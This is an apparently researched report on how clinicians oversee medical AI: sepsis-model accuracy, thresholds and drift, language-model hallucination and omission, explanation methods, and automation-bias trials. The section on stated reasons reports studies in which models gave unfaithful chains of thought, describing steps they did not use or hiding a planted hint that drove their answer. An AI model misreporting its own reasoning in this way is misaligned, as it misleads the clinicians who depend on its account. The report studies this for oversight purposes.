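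An overseer also needs to know whether a device's accuracy figure counts flags or visits. Sepsis occurred in about 3% of visits, and 221 of the Bayesian Health device's 1,895 flags (11.7%) were true. The per-visit figure is higher because one patient can set off several flags; about 19% of flagged visits involved sepsis. A nurse answering individual flags needs the per-flag figure, while a manager deciding how many patients to put on a watch list needs the per-visit figure.

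### The Epic sepsis model, then and now

Epic Systems, the maker of the deterioration index at Stanford, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of the model on 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays. The model was poor at distinguishing between patients with and without sepsis, and its risk estimates were inaccurate, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

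Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports a main result of 63% for the model, compared with 76% to 83% in the model's fact sheet. The usual measure for such results is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing would score 50%, or 0.5. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* recounts earlier research on admitted patients, which found that at the standard alert threshold the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value).

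Part of the gap arose because Epic and the study defined sepsis differently. One of the study's researchers, quoted in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. But Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. A model can predict a billing code accurately and still be of little use to a nurse, so an overseer should ask how the developers defined what the model predicts.

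In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, a gradient-boosted tree model that each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that this version was trained using Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis, rather than billing codes. In the largest test so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 visits across four American health systems.

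| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC across the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. The 2021 result is therefore poor evidence against version 2, but it still has some practical relevance because more than 100 organisations were using version 1 in August 2025, compared with 95 on version 2. To judge the alerts of "the Epic sepsis model", an overseer needs to know which version the hospital uses. Reviews can also fail to separate the versions. TechTarget reports a review of 22 studies that gave the sepsis model an average AUROC of 0.65 and the deterioration index 0.79, but the review's search ended in August 2025, so it could not include the four-system test.

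Version 2's scores are also unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. This removed 30.1% of septic visits at Michigan. A nurse receiving a new patient needs to know that she can infer almost nothing from a low score at that point.

The study did not examine whether version 2 saves lives. Every site had tuned the model first, so a hospital that skips tuning cannot rely on these results.

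### Thresholds and confidence scores

A threshold is the score at which a model raises an alert, and choosing it means judging which errors a hospital can tolerate. Lowering it catches more cases but produces more false alarms. Drug manufacturers face a similar choice when they set acceptance criteria for a vial inspection model.

A threshold that is right for one hospital can be wrong for another. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases with version 2 required a threshold of 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss more than the 40% of cases it misses at 14. Similarly, other hospitals can't determine their own thresholds from Stanford's threshold of 65 on the deterioration index.

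Hospitals can also suppress repeat alerts for a set period, such as eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues calculated that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though it cannot make any alert more accurate. Staff on such a ward need to know that eight hours without a new alert may be due to the suppression and not because the patient has improved.

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the condition. Many scores that run from 0 to 100 look like percentages but are not probabilities. According to the ImmunoScore's documents, a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis. It falls in the "medium" category, in which 20 of 157 patients (12.7%) in the validation study had sepsis.

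The words attached to a score can mislead too. The ImmunoScore's "high" category is labelled "sepsis likely", but only 101 of the 276 patients in it (36.6%) had sepsis. A doctor who took "likely" to mean more likely than not would overestimate the risk. In the "low" category, labelled "sepsis unlikely", 7 of 232 patients had sepsis.

The eCARTv5 deterioration score uses another scale, based on specificity, with default alert levels of 93 and 97, according to Innolitics. A score of 93 reflects how few patients who remain stable score that high, not a 93% chance of deterioration. The screen shows the observed odds of deterioration beside the score, and a nurse should use those odds when explaining the risk to a colleague.

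### Subgroups and drift

A model's average performance can hide groups of patients for whom it works less well. The electrocardiogram software performed differently by age and body mass index, although tests found no significant difference by sex, race, hospital site or recording device. An overseer needs to know in which groups a model misses more cases, because a negative result is less reliable in those groups.

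A finding of "no significant difference" between patient groups does not rule out a substantial gap when the groups are small. Suppose a test includes only 20 septic patients from a minority group and the model flags about 79% of them. By a standard approximation, the true sensitivity in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 97%. The Bayesian Health test had only 233 septic visits across all its groups, so it could have missed a substantial gap.

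A model's performance can vary with patients' illnesses as well as their demographics. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. Because the comparison is between hospitals, it does not prove that the model fails in individual cancer patients, but it gives a cancer ward good reason to check how the model performs on its own patients. For version 2, Wong and colleagues compared performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Differences mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major sign that any of these characteristics affected performance independently.

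Drift is a change in inputs or conditions after a model is tested, and it can mean that the tested performance no longer holds. For example, a laboratory may replace an analyser, or a hospital may start to admit a different mix of patients. The ImmunoScore's developer faced such a change from the start, because the validation study used frozen blood samples for two of the inputs, while hospitals would usually use fresh ones. When the developer compared fresh and frozen samples, three results moved to a neighbouring risk category, but all three scores were close to a threshold and changed by less than 0.4 points. The comparison found little harm, and a hospital can ask for a similar one when one of its own inputs changes.

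Clinicians can cause drift by responding to a model's alerts. A new alert may prompt doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics. Researchers use those orders to decide who had sepsis, so the model can appear more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues describe this as a widely recognised problem with no standard solution. Sepsis rates at their four sites did not change significantly after they adopted version 2, which is reassuring but indirect evidence against this effect.

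A ward nurse should report warning signs such as a sudden jump in alerts, a score that never changes, or a run of odd results after a software update.

### How language models fail differently

Overseers need different checks for a language model than for a sepsis model, which produces a number or a flag and errs by raising false alarms or missing cases. One page of a language model's prose can contain forty correct statements and a wrong one, all in the same confident style.

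The best-known limit is hallucination, in which a model writes fluent text that is invented. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026) collected 147 sets of comments from 10 physicians who used automatic summaries of patients' records. Most comments were positive, but in one summary the model described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate". The sentence would not have looked wrong to a reader who had not seen the original record.

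The details a model invents are often plausible reasons for a clinician's decision. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), which used simulated primary care records, describes a summary stating that a doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's control was worsening. The doctor had in fact raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (2026), which examined calls about heart attack patients, models several times recorded a drug as given when the caller had only said that staff were considering it or had it ready. This error could lead the receiving team to withhold a dose the patient still needs. Two of the 31 summaries also put events in the wrong order.

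Omission is probably a larger problem than invention. The physicians who assessed record summaries reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from model-written clinical notes. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or management. Omissions are also harder to catch because nothing on the page looks suspicious. An overseer who reads the summary first and then looks up its claims will find inventions but can easily overlook a missing allergy. Starting from the source, with a short list of facts the summary must include, helps the overseer catch both kinds of error.

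An error rate per sentence can make a document seem safer than it is. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing invented information, a 30-sentence note would have about a 36% chance of containing some. Real errors may cluster, so this is only an illustration.

Rates also depend heavily on the model and the task. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found hallucination rates of 23% to 25% in four models working on reports of thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a blood vessel. Nearly half of the hallucinations concerned which side of the body the vessel was on. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) found both invented details and omissions in summaries of 100 emergency visits by the older models GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but individual errors had a low potential for harm on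 average. The comparison with clinicians showed that human summaries also have flaws. Raters preferred the model's version in 25 of 70 cases, and one clinician's summary left out something significant. These studies count errors in different ways, so a hospital cannot pick one rate and apply it to its own tool.

Language models can also give different answers to the same input. A model calculates probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software commonly picks among the likely fragments at random. Each choice changes the probabilities for everything after it, so two summaries of the same record can mention different things. Settings that reduce the randomness make answers more repeatable, but a model can still repeat a mistake every time. An overseer therefore can't verify a summary by rerunning it and getting the same answer, though conflicting answers are a clear reason to check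 the record.

The wording of a question also affects the answer, because the question is part of the input from which the model calculates those probabilities. Suppose a doctor asks, "Why did this patient's kidneys fail?" The model may offer an explanation even if the kidneys are healthy. It can more easily give a negative answer if the doctor asks, "Is there evidence of kidney failure in this record, and where?" The doctor can then check any passage it cites. A hospital that rewrites a tool's standing instructions should test the tool again, because the earlier error rates were measured with the old instructions.

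### What everyone needs and what a specialist needs

Overseers do not need to understand gradient boosting or calculate an AUROC. The figure would not even tell them how far to trust an alert. In the four-system test, MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, 0.92, and 20% of its flagged visits were true cases. Oregon, at 0.85, had 26%, partly because sepsis was more common there. What a nurse or doctor needs is the local result in plain numbers, and someone with statistical training has to produce it. The FDA's 2024 order requires manufacturers of sepsis software to have procedures for telling users about its current performance, which gives that specialist something to ask for. A reasonable division of knowledge would look like this:

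| Subject | Every overseer | Technical specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Recognise a patient, setting or task outside it | Compare the developer's test population with the hospital's own patients |
| Alerts | Know how many local alerts are true and how many cases the model misses | Calculate both from local data, per alert and per patient |
| Thresholds | Know that no alert means only "below the threshold" or "silenced" | Model the effect of each threshold so that clinical leaders can choose one |
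| Scores | Know whether a number is a probability | Test calibration and correct it where possible |
| Subgroups | Know for which patients the model does worse or lacks testing | Measure performance by group and report the uncertainty |
| Drift | Recognise warning signs and know whom to tell | Track inputs, software versions and results over time |
| Language models | Check against the source for inventions and omissions | Test repeated runs and changes of wording, and measure error rates for the task |

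## Can explanations make an opaque model checkable?

Accuracy figures describe how a model performs across many patients, but an overseer has to judge one output at a time. Many products therefore show an explanation beside the output, such as a coloured map over a scan or a list of the measurements that raised a score. Most of these explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate calculation produces them after the model has run, and the model itself remains opaque. They have proved useful to people who test models, but the evidence that they help clinicians reject wrong outputs is much weaker.

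### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The most common method was Grad-CAM, which works on neural networks that reduce an image to a stack of coarse grids, each responding to a visual pattern.

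1. The software takes one output, such as "pneumonia", and calculates how much its score would change if the values in each grid rose slightly.
2. It averages these changes to give each grid a weight.
3. It adds up the weighted grids, drops any negative totals and stretches the result over the original image as colour.

A simpler method, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes.

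Suppose a heat map highlights the lower right lung on a chest X-ray. It shows the radiologist which area influenced the model's output, but not what in that area did. The model may have responded to infected tissue, a tube or the shadow of a rib, so the map could look the same even if the patient had no pneumonia.

### SHAP values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each input, or feature, an importance value for a single prediction. SHAP uses a game theory method for dividing a payout fairly among players. The features are the players, and the payout is the difference between this prediction and the average prediction (*Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP*, 2019).

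In an invented example, a model predicts the risk of deterioration from two features: breathing rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of many severely ill patients.

| Predicted risk | Normal lactate | High lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal breathing | 4% | 8% |
| Fast breathing | 12% | 40% |

If the four kinds of patient are equally common, the average prediction is 16%. A patient with fast breathing and high lactate gets 40%, so SHAP has 24 percentage points to share out. It does this by revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order:

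- **Breathing first:** the average prediction for patients with fast breathing is (12 + 40) ÷ 2 = 26%, so breathing adds 10 points. Revealing the lactate takes the prediction to 40%, which adds 14.
- **Lactate first:** the average for patients with high lactate is (8 + 40) ÷ 2 = 24%, so lactate adds 8 points. Breathing then adds 16.

Each SHAP value is the average over the two orders. Breathing gets (10 + 16) ÷ 2 = 13 points and lactate gets (14 + 8) ÷ 2 = 11, which add up to 24.

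If the patient's breathing returned to normal, this model's prediction would fall by 32 points, to 8%. A nurse could easily misread the 13 points as the amount the risk would fall. Even the 32-point drop would not necessarily mean the patient had improved, since a sedative could slow the breathing while making the patient worse.

When a model has many features, there are too many orders of them to calculate, so software approximates. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the general-purpose approximations assume that features are independent and that the model is linear. But sick patients often have fast breathing and high lactate together, so a calculation that treats them as independent may give too much weight to combinations that rarely occur.

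SHAP values don't show whether the 40% is right. If the laboratory had mixed up two blood tubes and the lactate result came from another patient, the values would still be 13 and 11 and would still add up.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the opaque model near a single case with a simpler model. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's data and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a short weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the real patient most heavily. The features with the largest weights become the explanation.

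Because LIME picks the altered copies at random, two runs can rank the same patient's features differently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty. Even a stable explanation that matches the model doesn't show that the prediction is right, because LIME imitates the model, including its errors.

### Reasons that a language model writes

Language models can write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps that leads to an answer. These steps are faithful if they correctly identify the factors that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of an unfaithful explanation. To add 36 and 59, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku partly used something like a memorised table of approximate sums, but when researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding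 digit by digit and carrying the one.

Researchers test faithfulness by changing the question and checking whether the answer and the reasons change with it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they added a hint naming a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasons, while Claude mentioned it in about half of cases. A referral letter with the wrong diagnosis might sway a model in the same way, and the doctor could mistake the model's agreement for an independent second opinion.

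Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out, one at a time, the passages that the models had quoted to support their answers. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because a case often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so losing one would not change a good doctor's mind either.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited clinical details in exam questions. In 72.9% of these edits, the models kept the same answer and their written reasoning did not reflect the change. When "acute" mountain sickness was changed to "chronic", for example, one model went on discussing the acute form. Clinicians who checked 197 edited questions thought the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. Keeping the answer was therefore rarely a mistake, but it is worrying that the reasoning left out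 the new fact. How often this happened ranged from 26% to 96% across the models, most of which were small and openly available, so a hospital cannot assume that its own product behaves the same way.

Some researchers think the problem is overstated. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that tests with hints can exaggerate unfaithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment, limited to one type of hint, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found them more faithful, but not entirely so.

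Reading a model's stated reasons carefully does not show an overseer whether they produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a rationale can be complete and medically correct without having caused the answer. A correct answer does not guarantee that the stated reasons are faithful, either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical decision support, reports that correct answers often had less faithful reasons than incorrect ones.

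A model's stated reasons can be useful even if they don't reflect how it reached its answer. If a model writes that a patient's potassium has risen from 4.1 to 6.0 since yesterday, a pharmacist can check this claim about the patient by looking up both values, whether or not the potassium influenced the model's answer. But the pharmacist should not infer from the explanation that the model considered nothing else.

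### The case for explanations

Explanations are most useful for finding models that get the right answer for a bad reason. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* shows two brain scans that a model correctly classified as containing a tumour. An explanation tool showed that the model relied on the tumour in one scan and on the patient's eyeball in the other. Both classifications would count as correct when measuring the model's accuracy. Developers now often remove eyes and skulls from such images before training.

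*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a non-medical model that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 92.4% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on a quirk of the data set that would not have helped with other documents.

*Why Should I Trust You?* distinguishes between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. In its experiments, non-experts using LIME could pick which of two models would do better in the real world. They could look at explanations for several cases and notice a pattern, but a clinician with one patient has only one explanation.

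The draft Annex 22 on AI in medicine manufacturing would require companies to record which features contributed to a model's decisions during testing. The US exemption for decision support software depends on whether professionals can review the basis of a recommendation. According to Proto (2021), the Royal Society has published a policy brief supporting explanations, and the EU has increasingly advocated a "right to explanation".

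### The case against relying on them for single decisions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to build justified trust or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. They want developers to instead validate models thoroughly in many different populations.

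Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) object in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* that a post hoc explanation comes from a second, simpler procedure while the opaque model still makes the decision. Users may wrongly believe they understand the model better, which the paper calls "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. Two nearly identical patients can also get quite different explanations. The argument does not apply to models simple enough to follow directly, such as a short published scoring rule.

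The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always put results ahead of explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it worked. On this view, a hospital should ask for proof that a model is accurate and improves care. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) discusses a related proposal to use randomised trials for high-risk models.

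Some argue that the need for an explanation depends on the risk. *AI agents in Alzheimer’s disease management* cites a systematic review that concluded that an accurate but opaque model can be acceptable for low-risk screening, while high-risk interventions need a full justification. It also suggests holding AI to the standard expected of human reasoning, since consultants aren't expected to explain their decisions by describing the activity of their neurons. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (2022) similarly recommends enough explanation to use the output safely, without trying to be exhaustive.

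London's argument also has a gap, because tested accuracy is an average and may not hold for a patient unlike those in the test. But an overseer cannot reliably identify such a patient from a heat map or a SHAP value either. When an overseer suspects that a patient falls outside the tested population, the statement of intended use is a better guide than the explanation. London's view therefore seems stronger for single outputs, as long as somebody has tested the model on patients like the one being treated.

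### Experiments on whether explanations help

In a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

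| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit remains possible. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the difficulty is that clinicians have to understand what the explanation means.

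More recent evidence on imaging is similar. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 25 of the 33 studies that measured understanding reported that explanations improved it, and 24 of 33 reported more trust. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, clinicians accepted 86% of deliberately wrong outputs. Both positive studies used designs meant to provoke doubt, and one of these presented contrasting explanations, as in a court case.

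Explanations also added little to the AI's advice in two of the review's stronger studies. When 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In a working emergency department, 45 doctors received predictions with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses. The evidence as a whole is weak, since Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, mostly because so few clinicians took part.

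The most favourable recent result comes from a study of written reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups that each diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, with one group given only a diagnosis, one a ranked list of five diagnoses, and one a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. Radiologists who saw the reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

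Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their view that the reasons helped radiologists spot errors. The reasons did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting wrong advice, which they followed 30.4% of the time with reasons and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time with the bare diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases against 75%), and the radiologists' advantage from seeing the reasons was no longer significant in cases where every version of the advice was equally right or wrong.

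The ranked list did worst. When its first suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. This is surprising, because showing several diagnoses would seem to encourage radiologists to consider alternatives. But the result rests on few cases: judging from the accuracy figures, the advice was wrong in only four of the 20 cases with reasons, five with the bare diagnosis and seven with the list.

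The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often raised trust in good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones. Occasionally, however, they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

### Who should learn to use explanations

Explanations are most useful to people who test a model before use or investigate a run of errors. A hospital's technical specialist should learn to compare explanations across many cases, repeat them to see whether they are stable, and look for features that should not matter. Validation staff on a filling line can do the same with heat maps of test vials, to see whether the model is responding to cracks or to glare. They still need to confirm any suspicious pattern, for example by removing the glare and testing the model again.

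Doctors, nurses and pharmacists should learn to use an explanation as a list of things to check. If a high lactate drove the score, they can check that the result is recent and belongs to this patient. A highlighted passage in the original report helps drug safety staff more than a paragraph of the model's reasons, because they can compare the passage directly with the form. They still have to read the rest of the report for anything the form omits.

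Newer staff may need the most help using explanations safely. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior nurse said that junior colleagues need explanations more than senior ones do, and a senior doctor said that they would reconsider if given a plausible explanation. Reconsidering is sensible if it leads the clinician to check the patient again. But junior staff may also be less able to tell when a plausible explanation is wrong.

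Training for every role should warn that an explanation describes the model, possibly inaccurately. A strange explanation, such as a heat map centred on a patient's eye, is a good reason to look further. But an output can be wrong even when its explanation looks sensible, so the overseer still has to check the output against the patient, the vial or the source report.

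## Do clinicians catch wrong AI outputs?

Clinicians catch some wrong AI outputs and accept many others. In most experiments, they do clearly worse when the AI is wrong than when it is right, and experience reduces this effect but does not eliminate it. It is less clear how much of the problem is specific to AI, since doctors also follow wrong advice from people. Researchers also disagree about whether having a doctor check a strong model's outputs makes the results better or worse.

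### A trial with planted errors

The most direct test of trained doctors is a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. They reported it first in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and later in *NEJM AI*. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

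In Lahore University of Management Sciences' trial *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors had access to the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as errors trained doctors should be able to identify.

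In Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), three physicians marked doctors' answers without knowing what each doctor had seen. The scoring plan gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, the leading diagnosis and sensible next steps, so a doctor who chose the wrong leading diagnosis could still score fairly well.

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
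|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the 14-point difference runs from 9.1 to 18.9 (the preprint gave 8.3 to 19.7). Even the low end would matter to patients. The averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If the errors caused the whole unadjusted gap of 11.6 points, doctors lost about 23 points on each flawed case. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

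The trial cannot show whether training helped, because every doctor in it was trained. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points or many more. It does show that 20 hours of this training did not protect doctors from errors they were supposed to be able to spot. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) has since tested small prompts to doctors as a remedy.

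### Would wrong advice from a person do the same?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that the effect it found resembles that of any wrong information. A mistaken referral letter or a colleague's confident guess can also mislead a doctor. On this reading, the trial measured the harm done by bad advice, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for it because the term implies that doctors accepted advice from a machine that they would have questioned from a person.

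The trial cannot show whether automation bias lowered doctors' scores, because both groups had access to ChatGPT. Testing this would require a third group of doctors who received identical flawed recommendations but believed a human expert had written them. If they lost as many points, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right, and if they lost fewer, the difference would be automation bias. A fourth group with no advice would show how far the flawed recommendations lowered scores below what doctors would have managed alone. This is unknown because ChatGPT's correct answers may have raised the control group's score of 84.9%.

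The closest existing experiment is *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021). In it, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine each reviewed eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

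Radiologists were 40% more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors were 38% more accurate. Whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much. Doctors who say they distrust AI may therefore be no less likely to follow its wrong advice than doctors who like it.

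Individual doctors varied widely. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, while 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other doctors rejected all the wrong advice they saw. None of the personal characteristics measured significantly predicted who would be susceptible to wrong advice.

This evidence favours the reply but leaves some doubt. A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same materials but gave only correct advice. It found that doctors were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from AI, so labels can matter. Language models also write long, fluent arguments for their answers, unlike the short advice in these experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that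 such fluency makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

For a hospital, the dispute affects what training should cover more than whether staff need it. If wrong advice does the same harm whether it comes from a colleague or a model, staff need general diagnostic habits that guard against both. But a model's mistake can mislead more people than a colleague's, because it can recur for every doctor who uses the model.

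### When patients' outcomes contradict the model

Doctors in the Pakistani trial had to use their own medical knowledge to find the errors. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) made the task easier in one respect by giving doctors evidence that the AI was wrong. They ran two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians after exclusions.

The physicians imagined treating an invented disease with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because patients in both groups had the same chances of recovery. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

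| | Experiment 1: drug works equally well in both groups | Experiment 2: drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
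| Average rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a useful drug from many patients because of a false label. In the second, they came to believe that a useless drug worked, especially for the patients the AI had favoured.

Patient counts from the second experiment show how the false belief can survive. An average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, of whom about 16 recovered, and about 11 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, of whom about 8 recovered. Anyone who remembers successful treatments will recall twice as many in the first group. The recovery rates are identical, but a physician would notice this only by dividing recoveries by treatments and then comparing treated with untreated patients. Because the physician followed the label, the first group had only about seven untreated patients for that comparison.

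In the first experiment, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug. An earlier version of the study tested members of the public and did not attribute the classification to an AI. They were misled in the same way, which again suggests that people defer to labels in general.

The task was artificial. Physicians had no medical history or test results to consult, and they knew nothing about how the AI had been tested, so they may reasonably have assumed that it worked. The researchers also relied on participants' word that they were doctors. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions. Still, the experiments give good reason to doubt that clinicians will notice a failing model simply by using it for long enough.

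### Radiologists and mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?* recounts the best-known imaging experiment, from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

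| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment measured reactions to invented suggestions, 30% of which were wrong in the main set, so the percentages don't indicate error rates in a working clinic. Hospitals should still conclude that seniority alone does not qualify someone as an overseer.

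*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* covers 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% of the time when the AI was wrong.

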